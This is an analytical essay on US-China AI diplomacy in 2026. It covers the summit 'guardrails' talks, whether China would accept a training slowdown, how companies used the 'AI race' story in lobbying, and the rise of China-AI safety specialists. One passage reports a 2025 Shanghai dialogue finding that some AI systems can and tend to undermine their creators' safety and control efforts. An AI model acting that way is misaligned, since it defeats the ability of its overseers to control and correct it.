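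### The pacing proposal and the charge of fearmongering

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but did not yet call for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic has also proposed that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of frontier models to gain time for alignment research. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, that proposal came with "strict limitations".

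Amodei is poorly placed to persuade Beijing to slow down. He supports strict controls on chip exports to China, and he has argued that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. His September essay described both the grave risks of AI and a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance, as Lim (2026) reports in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*.

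The essay combined a warning about AI with a warning about China, so it is hard to tell which one Guo was rejecting. His words "confrontation" and "competition" fit the warning about China better, while "fearmongering" could apply to either. He did not say whether China would accept a limit on frontier training, so citing his reply as a refusal goes beyond what he said.

### What the two governments agreed

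The two presidents had already discussed the subject in Beijing in May. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) lists an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails" among the visit's few concrete results, but the two sides signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Officials held a first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's September state visit to Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

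On 24 September, the day of the main talks, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. China's account of the talks is different. In that account, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed to continue the dialogue and to work together against the misuse of AI. But he did not ask for a limit on AI development in that account, so Trump may have been right about China's position on that narrower point.

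The two governments then published separate lists of results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the American list, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. For that meeting, the American column in the table relies on television interviews with Trump and Bessent, and the Chinese column relies on Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

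| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Washington: terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Washington: next exchange | By November | In November |
| Washington: emergencies | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
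| Shenzhen: rules | Agreement that "minimum guardrails" would be good | Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI risks |
| Shenzhen: military AI | Agreement that humans must take part in major military decisions | Not mentioned |

The difference over terminology matters less than it seems to, because Trump calls all AI "super intelligence". The American name therefore does not mean that the two countries have begun negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

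The differences over Shenzhen are more serious. Trump told NBC that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of a minimum guardrail, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that he told Fox News both leaders supported safety regulation and would work on reasonable rules. Xinhua's account doesn't mention guardrails, possibly because it mostly reports what Xi said. But it does record one agreement between the two sides, an action plan for the relationship as a whole. If Beijing had thought it was also accepting limits on AI, Xinhua could have listed them there.

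The most specific limit anyone announced that autumn concerned military AI. Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and that competition over AI would not affect this. Even if China confirms the rule, it covers only how armies use AI, so a country could obey it and still train the most powerful model it can.

Trump had meanwhile made clear that he did not want a stronger agreement. In Shenzhen he spoke against "globalist regulation" and said he would not allow strong rules to suppress the technology. In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

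The autumn was therefore a poor test of whether China would refuse a mutual slowdown, because the American government never offered one. Beijing did show that it will talk about AI risks and set up an emergency line, but these steps commit it to little. Neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other, although American officials had earlier suggested alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Before the Washington summit, Campbell wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two countries might cooperate on the worst dangers, which is roughly what followed.

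### Why American terms look like containment

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The day after the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. After this, Chinese officials would have had good reason to wonder whether an American proposal to slow down was meant to slow both countries.

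China's willingness to slow down depends heavily on the form of the limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best American laboratory trains its models with ten units of computing power and the best Chinese one uses one. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American laboratory's tenfold advantage. A common ceiling of ten units would stop the American laboratory from growing immediately, but let the Chinese one grow tenfold. China could sensibly refuse the freeze and accept the ceiling. Washington would probably prefer the freeze, and might see the ceiling as a Chinese plan to catch up.

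After Xi's state visit in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between China and the United States means consulting over differences and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was talking about the relationship in general, but this is more or less the Chinese objection to a freeze. A pause that preserved the American lead while the chip controls stayed in force would plainly be unfair by his definition.

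A Chinese refusal of American terms would not show that China refuses all limits. But Beijing has had opportunities to propose its own terms, and its published accounts of Washington and Shenzhen contain no proposal for a ceiling on computing power and no offer to slow down if the chip controls are lifted. People who believe that China would accept an equal limit are relying more on their understanding of its interests than on anything its officials have offered.

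### The comparison with climate policy

Kyle Chan thinks foreigners could learn from how China changed its mind about global warming. In *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026), he recalls that China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 but for years resisted binding commitments. Its power grid could not keep up with its factories, and peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent, so capping emissions seemed to mean limiting growth. Chinese negotiators argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should bear more of the cost. Some commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to hold China back, a suspicion much like Zheng's of American AI companies.

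Chan dates the change to the Chinese government's own study. Twelve agencies worked on it for four years, and in 2006 they reported that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government put clean technology at the centre of its Five-Year Plan. The talk of a conspiracy stopped at about that time, possibly in part because of censorship.

Chan argues that China wasn't cutting emissions only to import less oil and gas. If that were the only reason, he says, it would have kept burning coal, which it has in abundance, and would not be working to cut emissions from steel and cement. He concludes that Chinese leaders could also come to take large-scale AI risks seriously, without first believing that AGI is near, if they saw addressing those risks as a way to protect China rather than as a foreign demand.

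This is a plausible account of how Chinese leaders come to accept a danger, but it has several weaknesses as a forecast about slowing AI. The worst is that the process may take too long. China published its own assessment 18 years after the climate panel was founded, and took another five years to reach the 2011 plan. Chan quotes a 2007 speech, given a year after the assessment came out, in which President Hu Jintao still insisted that developed countries should cut emissions first. Many AI developers expect AGI in much less than the 23 years this took.

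China also dealt with climate change mainly by building solar panels, batteries and electric cars. These gave it exports and cheaper energy, but its emissions kept rising for more than a decade after 2011. A pause in AI training would give China nothing similar to export. The nearest equivalent to its climate policy would be a big investment in safety research and monitoring, which would be welcome but would not be a slowdown, because Chinese companies would go on training stronger models.

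China's role in AI also differs from its role in climate change. China is the world's largest emitter, so its cuts make a large difference to the climate. The United States is ahead in AI, and the comparison suggests that China would tell the leader to go first, as Hu did.

Finally, the droughts were in China, while most of the AI failures that Chinese media describe are American. A serious accident with a Chinese model might change officials' minds much faster than another foreign warning, but only if it was reported to the leadership as an accident. Wang attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to "control, not consent", and people who fear punishment may not report what they see. If the leadership later decided that AI was a danger to China, the same control could help, because objectors might go quiet as quickly as the climate sceptics did.

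### Whether China would keep a limit

Sceptics see Beijing's AI diplomacy as a bid for influence, and considerable evidence supports them. The China Media Project (2025) noted that in July 2025 China announced a plan for global AI governance that promised to guide the technology's safe development worldwide. China has since promoted a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai, and Roytburg writes that it is also courting other countries with open-source models. But a government can want influence and still keep its promises, and one that hosts an international safety organisation would lose more than most if it were caught cheating. The sceptics' view is better at predicting which agreements China will prefer than whether it will keep them. It suggests China will favour agreements that give it a leading role and place few demands on its companies.

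Weak oversight in China is a bigger problem. The regulators answer to the same leaders who would decide whether to break an agreement, and a Chinese journalist or judge who discovered a secret training run probably could not expose it. AI Frontiers also points to the limited resources of the country's AI safety association. The regulators' lack of independence makes enforcement faster when the leaders want companies to comply, as it did with ByteDance's Toutiao. An agreement might therefore work well while the leadership supported it, but other countries could be slow to find out if that support ended.

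Other countries would have to check for themselves whether China was complying. Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence usually limit the computing power that a developer may use for training, and rely on tracking AI chips and inspecting how data centres use them. Tracking would be difficult to start in China because estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought in are very uncertain, and Huawei's chips do not appear in American export records. Inspectors who found the chips would still need to see what they were being used for. Zhipu, for example, says that it uses its big cluster of Chinese-made chips to serve customers, and inspectors would have to confirm that none of the work was training.

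China would need the same assurances about America. American laboratories can use a new model internally before they announce it, so Chinese officials cannot learn what those laboratories have by watching their public releases, and would want inspectors in American data centres. Kratsios has said that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", which would very likely include an international inspectorate. Doubts about Chinese cheating are a strong reason to insist on inspections, but the American government currently opposes the kind of institution that could carry them out.

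Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they managed to define an AI incident and set a deadline for reporting one, it would be a small step and would not slow anyone down. But the first serious accident afterwards would show whether each government tells the other what it promised to.

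## Lack of knowledge or self-interest as the cause of misreadings

Americans who say that China would never accept a limit on AI are overconfident, because their government has not proposed one to China. The two common explanations for this kind of overconfidence are ignorance and self-interest. Most people who write about AI cannot read Chinese and have never studied Chinese policy. A race with China is also a good argument for giving AI companies money, contracts and freedom from regulation, so people who want those things have a reason to keep talking about one. Better advice should correct errors caused by ignorance, but it may do little about errors caused by self-interest.

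Self-interest and lack of knowledge can both explain misreadings, even by the same person. The Financial Times' *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025) calls the idea of an apocalyptic battle with China over technology "part delusion, part lobbying tool for Silicon Valley".

### The Most Dangerous Fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge has put forward much of the case that self-interest causes misreadings. He has long been concerned about race rhetoric. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They accepted that this talk partly reflected real changes, since China had just announced ambitious goals for AI.

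His 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, later a chapter in a book edited by Rangeley and Fairfax, goes further and disputes the strong version of the race story, in which the first country to reach superintelligence dominates the others for good. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks AI could plausibly reach a point where a lead becomes permanent, but he denies that two countries are competing for such a lead. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

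He gives three reasons. First, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost everyone who promotes the strong version is in the West, and it does not match how people in China describe AI competition. Second, the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. Third, many of the story's best-known promoters stand to gain from it through investment, looser regulation or political influence. He concludes that US-associated actors built and promoted the story almost entirely by themselves.

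Rendall and colleagues largely accept this, but they think some of those actors probably believe what they say while others may be exaggerating on purpose. They compare the technology industry to earlier interest groups that had privileged information, wanted competitive policies and overstated foreign threats.

Calling the race a "fiction" makes one claim about China and another about who tells the story, and the two need different evidence. The story could have started in America and still be true. Chinese officials who wanted to race might see good reasons to keep quiet, so their silence is only moderate evidence that they are not racing. Chinese companies have also become much more open about wanting AGI since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, which weakens his point that the real race is mainly American.

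### The 2026 paper on technology companies

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh published *When the Chips Are Down*, a longer study of the story's promoters, with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Hashim edits the AI publication Transformer, where Liu presented much of the work in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Liu traces the race argument from 2017, when China published its national AI plan, and records who made it, to whom and for what purpose. The evidence includes newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, companies' submissions to the government, lobbying campaigns and other journalists' investigations. Liu then compares the argument with Chinese policy documents and the views of China specialists.

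The main finding is that the technology industry used the story of an AI race to promote a broad set of policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. By 2026, Liu writes, many influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington assumed the race was a fact.

Evidence of this kind shows who made an argument and what they wanted, but not whether they believed it. Liu grants that some advocates are sincere. It is also hard to tell from this evidence how much the argument mattered, because Congress might have spent more on military AI anyway as the technology improved. Cases in which companies mentioned China also cannot show how often they lobbied without mentioning it.

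*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a separate study of the 2023–2024 Senate hearings on AI, found that industry witnesses first linked unrestricted AI development to the protection of American values, and that several senators then took up the link. This order is consistent with the industry's story having persuaded the senators, though they may already have held this view.

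In the hearings, China appeared both as the rival that would overtake a regulated America and as an example of too much regulation, with one participant warning against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". The second argument weakens the first, since a rival that regulates its own companies heavily has less to gain from American rules.

### How companies used the story

The table lists some of the clearest cases. Most come from Liu's article, but the wording of OpenAI's 2025 warning comes from *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

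| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors | Few restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests before release |
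| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the government's AI Action Plan | The Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | The election of candidates who support the industry |

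Altman's claim is the most damaging example, because one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 comments on the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. Anthropic and Google also invoked international competition in theirs, though the quoted passage from Google's comments does not name China.

Government officials use the same argument. According to Brookings, the Trump administration often cites the race as a reason to expand energy production and limit regulation of AI companies.

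Defence companies had an even more direct interest in warning about China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. According to Stanford's recent figures, American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's, so Wang's claim could be true only of a narrower kind of spending. Scale AI received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

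According to *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the large AI developers Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their AI at the start of 2024, but had all changed their positions within a year. Jacobin attributes the change to the prospect of Pentagon money.

Export controls are harder to explain by profit. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, with many industry members, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and equipment. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, attributes the policy to a shift in 2021 and 2022 from a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI to a worry that an authoritarian China would misuse it or reach AGI first.

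Some of the people behind the controls had also worked at CSET, which employs some of the best-known readers of Chinese AI documents. They may not have been China specialists themselves, but they could easily have consulted colleagues who were. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the controls too, unless they ignored those colleagues.

Companies then used the race story to argue both for and against controls on chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted tighter controls so that China would not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Each company's idea of how to beat China matched its own business, which is good evidence that interests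 affect the conclusions people draw from the race story. But people could use the same story to justify either policy, so believing in it did not settle what to do about chips.

### Replies to the charge of self-interest

A claim can be both self-serving and true. OpenAI has had an obvious interest in saying that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu also say their companies are. When someone benefits from a claim, that is a reason to check it against evidence about China.

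Some people who believe in the race have no obvious commercial stake in it, or draw conclusions that the industry dislikes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and points out that neither is meaningfully regulated. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that national-security experts in Washington objected in 2025 when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has a large commercial stake, but he has used the race to argue for chip controls and has also proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, including his own.

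Leopold Aschenbrenner's warnings about China could reflect self-interest or sincere belief. By spring 2026 his investment fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. It would profit from a huge American building programme whether or not China was racing, so he has a financial reason to keep warning of a race. But he published his essay shortly before he launched the fund, and someone who sincerely believed its predictions would also invest in them.

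Critics of the race story have interests as well. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says the story's loudest proponents are AI laboratories and investors who want lighter regulation and more government money. He has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and such businesses would benefit from the narrower export controls he recommends. Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project published an anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), to challenge the idea of a zero-sum arms race, so it was unlikely to endorse that idea. People who want to slow AI down also benefit if China is not racing, because that would remove the main objection to their proposal.

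Liu's article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND, which Liu lists among the influences on the Biden administration's thinking about China, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Liu's criticism of institutions with the same funder is some evidence of independence.

The critics also make mistakes about documents. Graylin writes that neither country's July 2025 AI plan mentions the other, but the American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Liu says the Chinese term for AGI is less loaded than the English one and implies broad application, but Zilan Qian thinks this reading can no longer be relied on since the 2026 Five-Year Plan.

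### How to tell ignorance from self-interest

The most useful way to tell ignorance from self-interest is to see what people do after a correction. Someone who was ignorant should change the claim, or at least stop repeating it, while someone who profits from it has a reason to keep making it. In April 2026 Chan gave a House committee on China figures showing how far American spending on AI exceeded China's. He said the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI. If a committee member later said that China was outspending America on AGI, ignorance would be a weak explanation.

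Nobody seems to have run this test systematically, but a few careers give a rough idea of the results. Schmidt predicted in 2017 that China would lead by 2025, and later praised it for applying AI while Americans chased AGI. His account of China changed a great deal while he remained close to the industry, which fits ignorance better than self-interest. But events, rather than specialists, may have changed his mind. Zuckerberg has been more consistent. In August 2026, eight years after his Senate testimony, he was still stressing "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

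The test works best on simple facts, such as whether the AI Plus policy mentions AGI. Specialists disagree on the larger question of whether Beijing wants AGI, so a writer can reject one specialist's correction by citing another. Policymakers may also have seen intelligence that the public has not, as Graylin concedes even though he thinks the race story is badly incomplete.

A change in someone's interests can also help show whether self-interest shapes their view of China. In 2016 Zuckerberg jogged through Tiananmen Square, which Liu describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later he warned senators about Chinese competition. His view of China may have followed Facebook's prospects there, which would be evidence of self-interest, but he also had new information, because China had published its national AI plan in the meantime. A better test case would be a company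 whose interests changed while the evidence about China stayed the same.

The direction of the errors is also evidence of their cause. People who only lack knowledge should sometimes overestimate China and sometimes underestimate it, and public predictions of the American lead have been both too large and too small. The lobbying examples all stress the danger from China, as one would expect from self-interest, but Liu and the other researchers were looking for such examples.

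Samm Sacks of New America suggests how the story could spread without much dishonesty. She told Liu that Washington insiders all know they can get something approved if they "attach the word China" to it. If so, lobbyists who try several arguments will find that the one about China works best and keep using it, whether or not they have carefully considered if it is true. Teaching them more about China would change little while the argument still worked. Expertise would probably help more among the people they lobby, such as congressional staff and intelligence officials, who can ask for evidence before they approve money.

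## How China specialists entered AI risk research

In 2017, when companies began to use the race argument in Washington, very few people worked on both China and the risks of AI, so congressional staff and officials had few people to ask for evidence about China. A doctoral student who translated Chinese articles was the first of these specialists to reach a wide audience.

### Jeffrey Ding's translations

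Jeffrey Ding was studying international relations at Oxford when the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of existential-risk research, published Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). In the paper he rejects four common beliefs, which 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* lists in its introduction to an interview with him:

- China's AI planning began with the State Council's plan of 2017.
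- Beijing directs Chinese AI from the top as a single project.
- China is winning an AI arms race.
- Hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics or safety.

Jeffrey Ding started ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations, which let people who read no Chinese see for themselves what Chinese writers were saying about AI. Ding (2019), in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, mentions a long essay on AI safety by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and cites the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua, who argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. English readers could therefore have known by April 2019 that prominent Chinese thinkers were discussing the dangers of human-level AI.

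ChinAI had about 4,000 subscribers after a year, according to Ding's biography for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and 10,000 readers by its fourth year, according to Ding's *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)*. It reached its 360th issue in May 2026. Readers who can afford it pay for the newsletter, and everyone else gets the same issues free.

### A think tank with $100 million

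The largest investment came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In January 2019 it recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI accidents, and its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains why it funded CSET. The foundation thought national-security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents, arms races and first strikes more likely. It hoped better advice would help. One of its reservations was that CSET might lead the government to regulate AI too early.

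Two of the founding staff knew China well. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of the Oxford centre where Ding worked.

By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, and further grants had raised its funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. It employs its own translators, under a manager who spent 14 years at the CIA, according to the CSET staff profile *Ben Murphy*.

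Some of CSET's work would be nearly impossible without researchers who read Chinese. For a study described in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to identify the Chinese military's suppliers. They found newer commercial companies as well as the traditional state-owned ones.

### ChinaTalk, Oxford, Carnegie and Concordia AI

ChinaTalk began as a part-time project and was in its eighth year in 2025. Its *Our Year in Review* reports more than 150 newsletter editions, about 100 podcasts and 65,000 subscribers for that year, and names four new analysts. ChinaTalk wants to respond to events rather than write the long reports that funders usually expect, so it accepts only money without conditions, which has limited its hiring.

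The Oxford China Policy Lab, where Zilan Qian works, mostly takes people with strong China backgrounds, teaches them the basics of frontier AI, and introduces them to technical experts and policymakers. Its co-founder Scott Singer described this training in *Scott Singer on AI and US-China Relations* (Frazier, Singer and Patja, 2024). Singer estimated in July 2024 that fewer than ten people outside government, in the United States and allied countries, had deep knowledge of Chinese AI, Chinese politics and US-China diplomacy. The group 80,000 Hours guessed under 100, but it was counting everyone who worked on coordination.

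Singer later moved to the Carnegie Endowment, where Matt Sheehan had written his histories of Chinese regulation. Singer now co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative, according to the author notes to Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Brian Tse, who co-wrote the 2018 career guide for 80,000 Hours, founded Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that after ChatGPT some influential people argued that China did not care about AI risk or was unlikely to act on it. Concordia published its first report on Chinese AI safety in 2023 and has updated it every year since. The company's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had reached its 31st regular brief by late October 2026. Concordia also tests frontier models and publishes the results.

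Other specialists reached similar conclusions without any interest in superintelligence. At the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak launched an essay series on stories about Chinese technology. They objected that companies used the supposed arms race to resist regulation and antitrust action. But they also wanted to hold both China and the United States responsible for violating people's rights, and complained that arguments over which state was worse distracted from this.

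### Career guides and reading lists

Members of the effective altruism movement noticed in 2018 how few of them knew China, and the movement then tried to produce more specialists. 80,000 Hours now directs readers to scholarships at Peking and Tsinghua universities, fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and grants from Coefficient Giving. It also suggests advising publishers on Chinese translations of books about AI safety. Training programmes for safety researchers have begun to admit China specialists. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, was a fellow of the Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars programme when she wrote for the Asia Society in 2026.

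Ding, Tse and two colleagues wrote a syllabus on AI and China, and other reading lists followed in 2023. The fullest is Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues' *China x AI Reference list* (2025), which grew out of a six-week discussion group. Four volunteers with backgrounds in China studies compiled it, and they admit that they struggled to find very good material on many subjects. They warn that official English versions of Chinese documents sometimes differ meaningfully from the originals, and that readers who don't know Chinese should be slow to form strong views. Gabriel Wagner now writes Concordia AI's briefs.

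### What the dialogues taught

Scientists, scholars and former officials from China and the West also meet in Track 2 dialogues, where they speak for themselves rather than for their governments. This lets them try out ideas that no official could yet propose. Concordia AI works on some of these dialogues, and Singer convenes others.

One of the clearest public results came from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai where, according to 80,000 Hours, participants including leading Chinese scientists agreed that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Western participants could no longer assume that their Chinese counterparts saw loss of control as a distant or foreign worry.

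Much of what they learned remains private. Singer said that people in Chinese AI spoke fairly openly off the record, but that researchers often could not publish what they heard. So few people worked on China and AI that readers could easily have guessed the source. The conversations may have taught a few Westerners a lot, but others cannot check the conclusions they drew.

It is also hard to tell whether the dialogues affected governments. *Ahead of Beijing*, by Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes unofficial meetings about loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing before President Trump's visit in May 2026. Kelly calls them the kind of foundation that serious dialogue needs. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that during the visit the two presidents agreed to set up an official AI dialogue,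 which promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. But the agreement does not show that the earlier meetings helped.

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an American who worked on the issue under President Biden gives a different account of how Beijing first agreed to talk. In this account, China initially rebuffed the Americans, partly because it resented export controls. It changed its approach after it realised that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. China could have made these diplomatic calculations without any meetings between scientists.

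### Where specialists had influence

The 2022 chip controls are the most important policy linked to this network. CSET had published an early paper on why AI chips matter, and by 2021 some of its former staff were working for the National Security Council and elsewhere in the government. But this does not prove that the paper led to the controls. The controls also fit poorly with Open Philanthropy's reasons for founding CSET. According to Transformer, they rested partly on the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, and Open Philanthropy had hoped to correct a similar fixation on superiority.

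CSET says its study of Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports. It made this claim in a report to its donors, but the chairman of the House committee on China did speak at the conference CSET organized around the study.

China specialists have also contributed to general work on AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng and Singer among its contributors, so people who knew the Chinese debate could correct mistakes before publication.

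Influential texts have also begun to use more Chinese evidence. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) directly cited Xi's remarks on AI to the Politburo. The table compares this testimony with three other prominent texts.

| Text | Date | Chinese evidence | View of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's chapter on China | June 2024 | No policy documents in 14 footnotes | It will compete fiercely once it recognises AGI's importance |
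| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | DeepSeek's technical papers, in English | It nationalises AI research, then seeks a deal |
| Chhabra's testimony | December 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | It is mobilising vast resources to overtake America |
| Thompson's essay | September 2026 | Primary sources, supplied by specialists | Specialists disagree about its commitment to AGI |

Four well-known texts suggest that the supply of China expertise was not the main problem, though they are not a fair sample. Ding's translations had been available free for six years when Aschenbrenner wrote. Demand probably mattered more. ChinaTalk's readership grew by 60 per cent in 2025, the year DeepSeek frightened investors.

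Better sources have not made every author less alarmed. Chhabra took Xi's remarks as evidence that the Party was trying to catch up with and surpass the United States. At the same session, Xi also called for systems to give early warning of AI risks, so writers with opposite views can both quote him accurately.

### Where people ignored them

Ding testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2019, but the commission's top recommendation in 2024 was still a Manhattan Project for AGI. Its membership changes, so the commissioners who voted may not have been the ones who heard Ding.

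The belief that China ignores AI safety has been even harder to dislodge. Ding rejected it in 2018 and Concordia AI in 2023, but Tse wrote in the Time article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that it still pervaded American policy and technology circles. The claim that China would race ahead if America slowed down has also persisted. In 2026, Alvin Graylin was still calling it one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

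Anthropic's position is a harder case, because the company does not lack expertise. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, it argued that America had only a limited time to secure its lead over China. Ding (2026), in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputed seven of the paper's assumptions. Among other things, he objected to these:

- Armies can put a new AI capability into the field within weeks. Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.
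- If Chinese models are about as good as American ones, China will win at putting them to use. Ding replied that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.
- Close competition makes developers less responsible. Ding was not convinced that a large American lead would produce safer AI, and noted that tighter chip controls would make cooperation on safety harder.

In January 2025, Ding had answered an earlier version of the argument by Anthropic's chief executive, apparently with little effect. But he partly accepted one of the company's claims, that the Chinese government might get first access to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws. One reader objected that Ding had not taken seriously the chance that AI will improve very quickly.

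The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will improve and spread, and expertise on China does not settle it. Anthropic could understand every Chinese document Ding has translated and still reject his conclusion.

### Who pays and who hires

Open Philanthropy has paid for much of this work. It has funded CSET, Transformer and study in the field, apparently without imposing a single view. CSET's foreign technology team, where Hannas works, tells American and allied officials that China is pursuing AGI aggressively, while Transformer published Liu's article on how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race. Both sides of that argument would lose money if the foundation lost interest in the field.

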